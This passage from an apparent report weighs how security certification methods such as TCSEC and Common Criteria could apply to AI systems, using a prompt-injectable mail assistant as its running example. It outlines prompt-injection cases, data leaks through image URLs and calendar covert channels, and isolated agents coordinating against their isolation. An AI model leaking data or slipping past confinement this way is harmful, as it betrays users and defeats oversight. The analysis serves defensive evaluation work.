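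All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini state this condition explicitly and add that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Winter and colleagues state the equivalent assumption for machine learning, that test data and future data come from the same unchanging process and that the examples are independent.

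An attacker breaks both halves of that assumption. Suppose one in 100,000 of the emails an evaluator might write would fool the assistant. The evaluator has a 97% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials, and would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. An attacker with a copy of the product can try variations automatically, keeping those that bring the model closer to obeying, until one works. Even blind guessing at one email per second would succeed in little more than a day on average. The attacker can then send the successful email to every user. Each attempt depended on the ones before it, and the failure rate on the attacker's emails to users may be close to 100%.

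The evaluator's 0.1% was correct for a different set of emails. Evaluators can and should search the way attackers do, but a search that finds nothing doesn't yield a failure rate either. One set of problems in the verification competition includes counterexamples that the designers deliberately hid where standard search methods struggle to find them.

### Configuration control survives

The last link in the A1 chain, secure delivery of the evaluated version, still works well for a learned component. A model's parameters are stored in a file, so the vendor can compute a short digital fingerprint of that file and sign it. Customers can then compute the fingerprint of their own copy and compare the two, which will differ if even one parameter has changed.

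The fingerprint has to cover a little more than the parameters. Different programs and processors round numbers slightly differently, so the same network can give different answers to a borderline input. The competition's organisers therefore fixed the hardware and the exact version of the software that ran the networks. An evaluated configuration would need to specify both, along with the instructions that the vendor places before the user's text.

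A1 vendors also had to check each new version for unintended changes, and this part of the link does weaken for a learned component. With source code, a reviewer can read the altered lines. Further training, however, may slightly change most of a model's parameters, and comparing the files shows that the model has changed but not what it will do differently.

### Did ordinary software ever have the whole chain?

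One could object that almost nothing has met the standard applied here to learned components. Only four evaluations ever reached A1, and even in those the link to the code was informal. Today's operating systems contain millions of lines of code that nobody has matched to a formal specification. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

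The objection is right about testing, because the 3/n bound applies to any program and attackers search ordinary software for rare failures too. In one respect, networks are easier to analyse than ordinary programs. A small change in input can send an ordinary program down an entirely different path, so a correct result for one input is little evidence about similar inputs. A network is mostly smooth arithmetic built from a few kinds of operation, so a verifier can check a whole region of inputs at once. This helps little with text, because there are no intermediate inputs between one word and another.

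The policy is hard to specify whether or not the component is learned. A programmer writing an instruction filter by hand would also have to define an instruction, and would probably end up with a long list of rules and many gaps. Companies train models for such tasks largely because nobody can write the rules. So the components that are hard to specify tend to be learned ones, even though training doesn't cause the difficulty.

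Training removes the stated purpose of each part. In ordinary code, however badly documented, a reviewer who finds a missing check can add it and argue from the surrounding lines that the flaw is gone. Few vendors would pay for as much work as LOCK took, but its developers knew what the work consisted of. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs differs from ordinary software in degree, and the difference may even favour the network. For Property 2, the difference looks like one of kind, at least for now, because a vendor with enough money could extend the chain of evidence to more of its operating system, while nobody yet knows what the equivalent work on a language model would be.

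## Can the evidence be built around the model instead of inside it?

The TCSEC never required that kind of work on application programs. An A1 machine could run a calendar program that nobody had read, and the Bell-LaPadula proof held even if the calendar was a Trojan horse, because the proof concerned only the mechanism that confined it. A vendor can treat a language model the same way, as an untrusted program that can act only through a small mechanism that people can analyse. This is the strongest argument for applying TCSEC-style reasoning to AI, because it needs no specification of the model.

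Early experience showed that the security mechanism has to be out of the program's reach. Schaefer recalls a mid-1960s time-sharing computer with no memory protection. He and his colleagues wrote CANCER, a program that took over the operating system and moved other users' programs around to make room for their own. When the staff installed monitoring programs, users found ways to abort or replace them. The Defense Science Board task force's 1970 report called for hardware and software that isolate all the security controls, including the audit trail, from user programs. A vendor's rule in a language model's instructions is about as exposed as those monitoring programs were, because the model processes the rule and an attacker's email as parts of one text.

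### A gateway for the mail assistant

Suppose the vendor takes away the model's ability to send mail. A separate program, the gateway, holds the password for the mail server and a list $A$ of approved addresses, and the model can only submit requests to it. The gateway has three operations:

- **Send** takes a recipient $r$ and a message $m$. If $r \in A$, the gateway sends the message and adds $(r, m)$ to a log. If not, it refuses.
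- **Approve** adds an address to $A$. Only the user can do this, on a screen that the model cannot control.
- **Remove** takes an address off the list, again only at the user's command.

The claim to prove is that every message in the log went to an address that was on the list at the time. The induction from the Bell-LaPadula example works here too, because the log starts empty, only accepted requests add to it, and the gateway checks each recipient before accepting a request. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its requests, so the claim would hold even if an attacker controlled the model completely.

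Property 1 is about mailbox content, but the gateway doesn't try to recognise it, because a model can paraphrase, translate or encode a secret. The gateway instead treats every outgoing message as if it contained a secret. This keeps the check simple, but the assistant can't send even a "thank you" to a new contact without interrupting the user.

The rest is ordinary engineering, but it is easy to get wrong. The gateway also has to check Cc and Bcc recipients. If it parses a recipient field as one address and the mail server parses it as two, mail can go to an address the gateway never checked. The vendor also has to block every other route by which data can leave. For example, if the mail program loads web images when it displays the assistant's summary, a hijacked model can put mailbox text into an image's URL, which sends the text to the attacker's server when the image loads.

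Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built something close to this gateway. In their example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has to send Alice the public parts of a private report once. A core program written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, checks every tool call. The recipient must match the address that a designated directory returned, and the text must come from the tool that strips out private fields. The core uses up the permission to send before the mail tool runs, so the agent cannot send twice by retrying after an apparent failure. The proofs assume that several other components work correctly, including the Python code around the core, the directory, and the tool that strips the fields. In this example, these are all conventional components that a laboratory knows how to examine.

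### Keeping incoming text out of the plan

A gateway checks actions after the model proposes them. Other designs limit what an incoming message can lead the assistant to propose. They defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

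CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The first model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program. The program might fetch job applicants' records, have them summarised and send the summary to a named recipient. The second model reads the records and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. An instruction hidden in a record can distort the summary or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

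This secures part of Property 2. If the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the program has no step that sends anything, so a fraudster's email saying "Please resend the March invoice" cannot cause a message to go out. But a user who says "deal with whatever the suppliers need" wants the steps to depend on the mail, and the first model has to write those steps before the mail is read.

The protection can also disappear when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of applicants. The coordinating agent pasted a summary containing the hidden instruction into its request to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address, even though every agent had followed its own rules. The fix,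 multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Buyers in the 1980s made a similar mistake about combining rated parts when they wanted a whole network to be "B1".

### What confinement costs in usefulness

Researchers usually test these designs on simulated office or customer-service tasks, some with planted attacks. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans first and then checks whether untrusted data flows into sensitive tools. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts a gateway with a proved decision procedure in front of five small open models. The tests differ too much to rank the designs, but each row compares results without and with the named protection.

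| Protection | Successful attacks or forbidden actions | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Flow checks (*SPA*) | 4 of 949 attacks, then 0 | 53.0%, then 29.0% |
| Gateway, customer-service tasks (Sankar and colleagues) | at least 33 forbidden actions, then 0 | 72.7%, then 70.9% |
| Gateway with read-only permissions, instructions hidden in data (Sankar and colleagues) | 22.3% of attacks, then 3.8% | 53.1%, then 12.5% |
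| CaMeL in each agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% of attacks, then 0.2% | down 21.6 points, on a separate benchmark |
| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% of attacks, then 0.0% | down 24.8 points, on the same separate benchmark |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.5, one of the models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, resisted every attack with no protection at all, and they warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's strength. The argument from the design is better evidence than the score. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a test that fits this argument more closely. It inserts the attacker's action directly after the model's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had taken over the model, so the result depends on the confinement and not on how easily the model is fooled. Its confinement design reduced usefulness by 8.6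 points when the researchers simulated a person approving some of the actions.

The amount of useful work lost depends mostly on how much of it resembles the forbidden work. In the read-only test, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents no permission to change anything, so most tasks in travel, finance and law became impossible. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely needed such changes, agents completed about 75% of tasks with or without the gateway, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Better models also lose less. With CaMeL, the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested lost 13.4 points, compared with an average loss of 21.6.

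Blocking an unsafe action doesn't finish the user's task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which a checker intercepted most unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

In designs that label sensitive information, restrictions also tend to accumulate, a problem that goes back to the 1960s. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that Schaefer worked on, gave each new file the combined restrictions of every file its user had opened in that session. Users kept creating files they couldn't open. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, found the same pattern in simulated teams of agents, where an agent that touches one sensitive item counts as sensitive from then on. More direct connections between agents slowed the spread of the labels, but no arrangement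 stopped it, so they argue that such systems need a way to lower a label. Trusted subjects served the same purpose in the Bell-LaPadula model. If a language model decides which labels to lower, it again becomes part of what has to be trusted.

Companies can already buy a gateway of this general kind. Amazon Web Services released one in March 2026 and says it blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it.

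### The falling price of a proof

The drafters of the TCSEC had given up on class A2 and its proofs down to the source code, but a few teams later managed such proofs for small programs. The best known is the machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification for every input. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

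Language models have since greatly reduced the labor that proofs require. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Even if both authors worked every day, that is less than seven person-months. The comparison with seL4 is loose, because the two teams proved different things and the later one started with better tools. The authors also designed the overall plan, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

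The xv6 proof covers the compiled program, which A1 never required. It implies that no user program, however hostile, can corrupt the kernel's memory or enter the kernel except through the official entry point. This guarantee is very close to what a gateway needs, because a gateway running on such a kernel, or inside it, would have a proved barrier between itself and the software that runs the model. The proof assumes that its description of the hardware is correct.

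Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and its partner Theorem worked on a larger scale. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs that Claude had written for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude proved that 239 such test programs would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines and exclude faults involving threading, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes. Along the way, Claude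 found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

For the mail assistant, this would rule out attacks in which a malformed email corrupts the memory of the code that reads it. It would not show that the gateway refuses unapproved addresses, since a program can send mail to the wrong person without crashing. Someone has to state and prove that property separately.

Stating a claim correctly is now harder than proving it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how a checked proof can mislead. Researchers asked a language model to translate the false step "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the right answer is 45) into Lean. The translation declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the premise is never true, and Lean accepts the false step as a theorem.

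A gateway's specification could also be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose it defines an approved address as any address the user has corresponded with, and the code counts incoming mail as correspondence. The proof would still succeed, and an attacker could get approved by sending the user one email. Amazon's product converts plain-English policies into its formal policy language, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that translations of this kind usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A person can read the formal version of an address list and check it, but this gets harder as policies grow. The three customer-service policies that Sankar and colleagues wrote took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean, and covered only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can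 enforce.

### What gets through a sound gateway

A hijacked assistant can do a lot of damage without breaking Property 1. It can send the salary spreadsheet to an approved supplier, or send the right invoice to a supplier whose account has been taken over by an attacker. A stricter policy could limit attachments or require the user to confirm each message, but people who confirm forty messages a day probably stop reading them.

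The assistant can also do harm through what it tells the user. When it leaves the fraud warning out of its summary, it makes no tool call, so the gateway has nothing to check. Sankar and colleagues found that in customer service and travel, attacks that worked through the reply text succeeded in 30.2% of cases with the gateway and 41.0% without it. No access rule can express this part of Property 2. CaMeL doesn't secure it either, since the model that writes the summary still reads the hostile text.

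Covert channels also remain. Suppose the assistant can edit the user's calendar, and outsiders can see when the user is free. A hijacked model could leak a password one bit at a time by marking half-hours as busy or free, even if the mail gateway worked perfectly. An eight-character password, at seven bits per character, would fit into 28 hours of calendar. The xv6 proof doesn't help, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one process cannot leak data to another.

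Finally, a proof about a gateway gives no assurance if the model can bypass it, and isolation has failed in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and coordinated their actions. An evaluator therefore has to examine the whole installation, including network settings, stored passwords and any other software the model can reach. Evaluators have methods for examining most of this because it is conventional software, but there is much more of it than the few hundred lines of the gateway.

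### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a far more ambitious version of this approach, with proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. These would require a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification would state which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof, or at least a quantified bound, that the system stays within the specification according to the world model.

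The mail gateway is a tiny instance of this scheme, and its world model has to cover only a list of addresses and a queue of messages. For an AI system that designs drugs, the world model would have to cover human biochemistry. Andrew Dickson objected to the programme on these grounds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs are about symbols, and that for most of the threats people worry about, nobody has a model of the physical world, or measurements of its current state, nearly detailed enough to make a proof meaningful.

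The proposal partly accounts for this by allowing a world model to be probabilistic or deliberately cautious. A cautious model of a drug's effects would only have to give an upper limit on the harm, not predict what happens in each patient. But showing that the limit is right takes laboratory work and clinical trials, which don't get faster when proofs become easier to produce.

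## What have Common Criteria evaluations of learned components tested?

Confining a model works only if something else makes the security decision. In a phone that unlocks by fingerprint, the recogniser makes that decision, and no proof about the surrounding code can show that it will reject a stranger's finger. Evaluators therefore have to test the recogniser itself, using methods specified in biometric protection profiles. The other precedent is MindSpore, Huawei's software for building neural networks, which received Common Criteria certificates in 2022 and 2024.

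### Error rates for a fingerprint reader

A fingerprint reader extracts measurements from a finger, compares them with a stored template and computes a similarity score. It accepts the finger if the score is above a threshold. BSI's *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021) defines two main errors:

- **False match rate:** the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.
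- **False non-match rate:** the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that the system wrongly rejects.

BSI warns that error rates can mislead because a vendor can push one close to zero by letting the other rise. For example, a threshold of 60 might let in one stranger in 1,000 and reject the owner 2% of the time, while a threshold of 80 might let in only one stranger in 100,000 but reject the owner 10% of the time. A vendor could also improve both rates by refusing to enrol people with faint fingerprints, so the German profile requires vendors to limit the failure-to-enrol rate too.

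A false match rate measures errors per comparison, whereas a false accept rate measures errors per transaction, which may include several tries. A thief with five tries against two stored fingerprints makes up to ten comparisons, so a false match rate of 0.01% could mean a false accept rate of up to 0.1%. Vendors can claim either rate, and a buyer who overlooks the difference could misjudge a phone's error rate by a factor of ten.

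### How a requirement became a statistical claim

Most security functional requirements can be checked with a yes or no. For example, a router's log either records why a certificate check failed or it doesn't. But no fingerprint reader could meet a requirement never to accept a stranger, so the technical community for biometrics wrote an extended component, FIA_MBV_EXT.1, in which the vendor states the maximum error rates it claims.

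A test on a limited number of people can only estimate those rates. Under Common Criteria's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022), a product passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is no higher than the claimed rate. The document works through a fingerprint reader whose vendor claims a false accept rate of at most 0.01%, with 95% confidence, and a false reject rate of at most 5%, with 80% confidence:

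- The vendor defines an impostor transaction as up to five tries, because the phone stops accepting fingerprints after five failures.
- By the same 3/n rule that applies to clean tests of a mail assistant, the vendor needs 30,000 impostor transactions without a single acceptance.
- The vendor can compare each person's fingers with everybody else's templates, so 174 people are enough: 174 × 173 = 30,102.
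- Each person also tries to unlock the phone as its owner, and at most five of the 174 may fail.

A vendor that instead claims a false match rate of 0.01% needs only 78 people, because each of a person's five samples then counts separately.

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and 30,102 comparisons among 174 people are not independent. If one person in 1,000 had a finger that matched many strangers, there would be an 84% chance that the group included no such person. Common Criteria accepts this loss of statistical confidence, which is probably the only way to keep the test affordable.

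The evaluator checks only the vendor's report and doesn't repeat the test, so the certified error rate is the vendor's own measurement. The report has to describe the test subjects by age, gender and ethnicity, the test conditions, and any samples the vendor discarded and why. The subjects can be the vendor's own employees, and the report usually stays confidential. Common Criteria justifies this by assuming that nobody uses the fingerprint for security-sensitive services and that the phone limits failed attempts. That may be good enough for unlocking a phone.

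### Fake fingers and faces

The strangers in that test present their own fingers. A real attacker may present a copy of the owner's, made of glue or silicone, for instance. Standards bodies call this a presentation attack. A detector for such fakes can mistake a fake for a real finger (measured by the attack presentation classification error rate) or a real finger for a fake (measured by the bona fide presentation classification error rate). The first rate is calculated separately for each kind of fake, because an average over many poor fakes could be low even when one kind works.

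The phone module uses a simpler measure, the share of fakes of one kind that unlock the phone. But if the vendor doesn't claim that the phone detects fakes, the phone can meet the module without being tested with any.

Vendors don't have to explain how their detectors work, so evaluators test them by presenting fakes to the sensor. Two laboratories that designed their own fakes might reach different verdicts on the same phone, so the community maintains toolboxes of tests for eyes, faces, fingerprints and veins. Each test comes with a list of materials, instructions for making and presenting the fake, and variations to try. Evaluators have to run every test for the type of sensor in the product.

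Common Criteria's *Biometric PAD Toolbox Overview* (2022) specifies that the evaluator makes three fakes from each of three people and presents each fake ten times.

| Times the fake succeeds | Result for that fake |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 in 10 | The phone passes |
| 2 in 10 | Ten more tries; the phone passes if none succeeds |
| 3 or more in up to 20 | The phone fails |

Three successes in 20 is 15%, the limit in the module. If the tries are independent, a fake with a true success rate of 15% would have about a 60% chance of going undetected. But the phone has to withstand all nine fakes, and if each worked 15% of the time, the phone would have only a 1% chance of passing. So the test is much better at catching a recipe that works on everybody than at catching a single unusually good cast.

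The limit is high enough to allow a fake that works 10% of the time, which would give a thief with five tries a 41% chance of getting in.

If the phone passes, the evaluator moves on to penetration testing, which has to finish within a week. The evaluator tries to improve the fakes that came closest to succeeding. For a vein reader, that could mean changing the paper or the infrared lighting, or copying somebody with thicker blood vessels. Natural body parts, such as a dead eye, are out of scope.

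An evaluator who finds a new kind of fake in recent research must report it to the community, which has to add it to the toolbox before the evaluator can use it, typically within two weeks. Each toolbox has its own version number, so the community can add a fake without reissuing the whole module. Requiring approval keeps results comparable between laboratories, but it limits testing to attacks that the community already knows about and has approved.

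### The German profile and ISO/IEC 19989

BSI's profile covers biometric verification systems in general, and vendors assemble it from packages. If a product has no fake detection, the vendor has to assume that the environment where it is used stops fakes. As in the phone module, the vendor chooses the error rates.

BSI took the wording of its biometric requirements from the first part of ISO/IEC 19989, the international standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems. For strangers, the requirement has blanks for two error rates, but for fakes it has a blank for the kind of fake that the product must recognise and none for a rate. BSI also declined to adopt the full set of attack metrics from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing fake detection, because it considered metrics unsuitable for a security certification. Presumably BSI was concerned that a rate measured on known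 fakes doesn't show how well a product would detect a new one.

The German profile is based on EAL2 but leaves out vulnerability assessment. BSI says that such an evaluation is "deliberately ignoring the fact that an attacker could try to circumvent" the product, for example with a new kind of fake. BSI assumes an attacker who uses only the obvious fakes that the evaluation covers, and it recommends the profile only where assurance about basic functions is enough. A buyer who sees the certificate but doesn't read the profile may not know what was left untested.

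### When the recogniser keeps learning

These tests don't depend on how the vendor built the recogniser, so they work as well for a neural network as for hand-written rules. Retraining complicates the testing. *Personal identification* (2024), a draft evaluation method from the European standards body CEN, has a clause on biometric products that use machine learning. The clause requires the laboratory to test these products on data that wasn't used to train them, and it distinguishes three cases.

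If the parameters never change after development, the test results remain valid for the life of the product. This reasoning is sound for tests with strangers' fingers but less so for tests with fake fingers, because attackers keep inventing new kinds of fakes.

If the vendor retrains the recogniser for an update, the laboratory evaluates it again as if it were a new product. Error rates may rise by at most half an order of magnitude, or about a factor of three. In the draft's example, a false non-match rate of 0.03 may rise to 0.8, which looks like a misprint for 0.08.

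If the recogniser learns from every use, the laboratory retests it remotely on a schedule. The first interval is four days unless the manufacturer sets another. The interval doubles if the results are at least as good as last time and halves if they are worse, but never falls below 24 hours. After each test, the laboratory restores the recogniser from a backup, because learning from the test data could improve its next results without improving its performance for anyone else.

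### What Huawei claimed for MindSpore

MindSpore is a library for training and running neural networks. Its certificates concern adversarial samples, images altered so that a model misclassifies them but a person sees nothing wrong. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) lists two certified functions: generating adversarial samples and hardening vision models against them. *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) lists the same two.

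Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) defines a new class of requirements, FAI, for artificial intelligence. The standard catalogue had no such requirements, and Huawei claimed no protection profile. One component of the class requires the product to carry out a named attack on named networks and lower their accuracy to a stated degree. The other requires it to apply a named defence and keep accuracy above a stated level. Huawei specified eleven attacks and two defences from the research literature or common practice. It gave results for two standard image classifiers, LeNet5 on handwritten digits and ResNet50 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

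One of the attacks uses the same calculus as training, except that it changes the pixels instead of the parameters, and in the direction that increases the error. A stronger version repeats the step several times. The defences mix altered images into the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Huawei reports these accuracies:

| Network and attack | Under attack, before hardening | Under attack, after hardening | Pass mark |
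|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, one step | 37.7% | 93.5% | 74.8% |
| LeNet5, five steps | 11.5% | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| ResNet50, one step | 16.0% | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| ResNet50, five steps | 0.0% | 43.6% | 34.8% |

The hardening clearly has an effect, although it also lowered ResNet50's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.9% to 83.5% in the five-step case. The pass marks are the weak point because each is set at 80% of the result Huawei had already measured, based on what the product could do rather than what a user would need. A hardened ResNet50 that misclassified 65% of attacked photographs would still meet the requirement. The attack requirements are similarly easy to meet. One attack on ResNet50 counts as effective even if the network still classifies 71% of the altered photographs correctly.

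These figures also apply only to particular attacks. Huawei's 43.6% is higher than the verification competition's certified accuracy of 35.5% for the same maximum change, but a better attack could lower Huawei's figure, while the certified figure would stay the same.

### What the laboratory did

The laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, repeated all of Huawei's tests and tried MindSpore's adversarial samples on other models. For the penetration test, it used samples from other AI frameworks to attack models that MindSpore had hardened. This was a better test than Huawei's own, because the hardened models had not necessarily been trained on those samples. The evaluators spent six weeks testing in each evaluation and found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

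That finding is hard to interpret because the public reports give no success rates for the attacks and the full evaluation reports are confidential. If the claim allows a hardened network to fail on most attacked photographs, an attack could succeed most of the time without contradicting it.

MindSpore 1.2 was evaluated at EAL2 and version 1.9 at EAL4, both with an added requirement for handling flaw reports. EAL4 requires much more evidence, but the claims barely changed between versions. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) gives the same accuracies and pass marks for the hardened ResNet50 as the version 1.9 target. The higher level gives a buyer more reason to believe that Huawei's engineers wrote the hardening tool carefully, but it doesn't indicate that the model is better protected.

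The laboratory did not certify any model either. Huawei states that the evaluation concerns generalised attack and hardening, "not the individual models themselves". The evaluation also excluded building applications that train a model or use a trained one. Huawei assumed that developers would use trustworthy training data, check the format of inputs and not retrain the model while it was in use. A vision model that a company hardens with MindSpore is therefore not certified, and the evaluation does not cover attackers who can tamper with the training data.

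### The publicity

MindSpore announced the first certificate under the headline "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+". The announcement describes capabilities in model security, privacy protection and explainability, but the certificate covers only part of model security. MindSpore includes privacy tools, and the security target describes them at some length, but Huawei made no security claims about them for the laboratory to test.

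The headline's wording is defensible, since MindSpore is an AI framework and did receive the certificate, but a reader would probably conclude that a laboratory had found AI built with MindSpore to be trustworthy. TÜV Rheinland (2022) stated on the certificate that it was not an endorsement of the product.

MindSpore also says that it worked with SGS Brightsight to set the security objectives, so the vendor and the laboratory that evaluated its product decided together what counted as secure. This was a new kind of product with no protection profile, so someone had to write the first requirements, and the laboratory's expertise must have helped. A profile would have involved buyers and competing vendors, who might have asked for more than 34.8%.

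### Could the mail assistant's vendor copy this?

The vendor could copy the form. A requirement might be that the assistant obeys instructions in incoming messages in at most 0.01% of trials, with 95% confidence. A toolbox could list the attacks that every laboratory must try. Evaluators already work with statistical requirements and toolboxes of this kind.

But the phone has two advantages over the mail assistant. In a fingerprint test, the testers know whose finger is on the sensor, so it's clear whether an acceptance was an error. The phone also stops accepting fingerprints after a few failures and asks for a password instead. A mail assistant can't stop accepting email after five suspicious messages, so an attacker can keep trying until one works.

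The tasks are also much narrower. A fingerprint reader outputs yes or no, and the two networks in Huawei's tests sort images into ten categories, so the laboratory can list the possible outputs and mark each one right or wrong. A mail assistant can write anything. An attack on it may consist of any text in any language, whereas a fake finger has to be made from some physical material.

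## What would a protection profile for an AI system have to say?

A profile for the mail assistant would have to specify threats, requirements, tests and pass marks that a laboratory could apply without asking the vendor what counts as secure. By late 2026 several groups were drafting material that could be reused in such a profile, though mostly for AI products in general or for image recognition.

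### The drafts of 2026

The committee behind the Common Criteria has two AI projects. In the first, ISO/IEC 26160, it is writing notes that explain how to apply the existing assurance requirements and work units to AI. It is also considering a class of security functional requirements for AI. Huawei had to define its own class for MindSpore, and a standard one would save other vendors from doing the same. ISO/IEC registered the project on 3 February 2026, and the working group had a draft by June. The notes on design evidence will probably be the hardest to write, because someone has to decide what a vendor should submit for a file of parameters in place of source code and module descriptions.

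France's ANSSI has been working on evaluation methods with French evaluation laboratories and other organisations since 2025. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, describes the result as a generic approach that extends the Common Criteria and is not tied to any use case or evaluation level. ANSSI wants international approval for it. A method this general could cover a mail assistant as well as a face recogniser, but a community would still have to define the threats and pass marks for each.

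CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, has written a modular profile for systems that use any kind of machine learning. It applies ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the assets that only AI systems have, whereas most research on AI security attacks the model itself. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that this approach can support a sound certification. The approach is practical because laboratories already know how to find a server flaw that exposes a model's parameters. But a fraudster can attack the mail assistant by sending it an email, without breaking into anything. Unless the profile also includes tests of how the model responds to hostile text, Property 2 (never obeying instructions in an incoming message) would go largely unexamined.

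CLR Labs takes its list of assets from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The draft went out to the national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and the listed publication date is 12 January 2027. If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The draft covers poisoned training data, tampered models, deceptive inputs, theft of confidential data and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and contain an attack. A chapter on testing deals with the attacker's knowledge and with acceptance criteria.

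This standard would leave providers more freedom than a protection profile does. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Under exact conformance, a provider that couldn't meet a mandatory requirement would fail. The freedom is understandable in a standard that covers so many kinds of system, but two providers could both comply after testing quite different things.

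### Which attacks should a laboratory try?

The committee's second project, ISO/IEC 25959, concerns the search for known weaknesses that evaluators must make in public sources before they start testing. A low-assurance evaluation should take no more than a few months, and for products built on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) there is far too much to read. The ISO/IEC proposal gives counts of research papers from 2022 to 2024 by the words in their titles. About 2,750 had "adversarial attacks", 613 had "poisoning attacks" and 568 had "deep learning privacy". Only 57 had "buffer overflow", a classic flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

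The comparison exaggerates the difference. Buffer overflows are an old subject, and people who find one in a product usually report it to a vulnerability database instead of writing a paper. Many of the 2,750 papers also presumably describe variations on a few basic attacks. Still, an evaluator can look up an outdated software library in such a database but will find no entry for a network the vendor trained itself.

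ISO/IEC proposes to filter the papers by attack potential, the five-factor score for the effort an attack needs. At a low assurance level, an evaluator could set aside any attack that requires more than a low-level attacker has. The generic scoring table doesn't mention deep learning, and its four bands don't match the three assurance levels in EU cybersecurity law (basic, substantial and high). Other fields, such as the smart card industry, already have their own tables. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) includes a separate factor for the attacker's access to samples of the device.

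The new table would use terms that papers on deep learning already report. The proposal doesn't say which term belongs to which factor, but most have a natural place:

| Generic factor | Deep learning term | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | Black-box or white-box access | The attacker sees only the model's outputs | The attacker needs the parameters, training data and details of the defences |
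| Window of opportunity | Number of queries to the model | A handful | Tens of thousands |
| Elapsed time and equipment | Computing time on graphics processors (GPUs) | Minutes on one machine | Weeks on many |

The fourth term, how visible the change to the image is, fits less easily because visibility makes one part of the attack easier and another part harder. A large, bright sticker takes less skill to design than an invisible change, but a shop assistant is more likely to notice it. Hub France IA (2026), a French industry association, rates attacks on AI by a similar set of factors, which suggests the general approach is not controversial.

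The proposal then sorts attacks by assurance level:

| Level | Example | What the laboratory concentrates on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Image recognition for personal use where security isn't critical | Black-box attacks by someone with little knowledge of deep learning; it skips attacks that require training a model |
| Substantial | A self-checkout that recognises drinks by sight | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world, such as a printed patch that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one; it spends little time on changes to the digital image |
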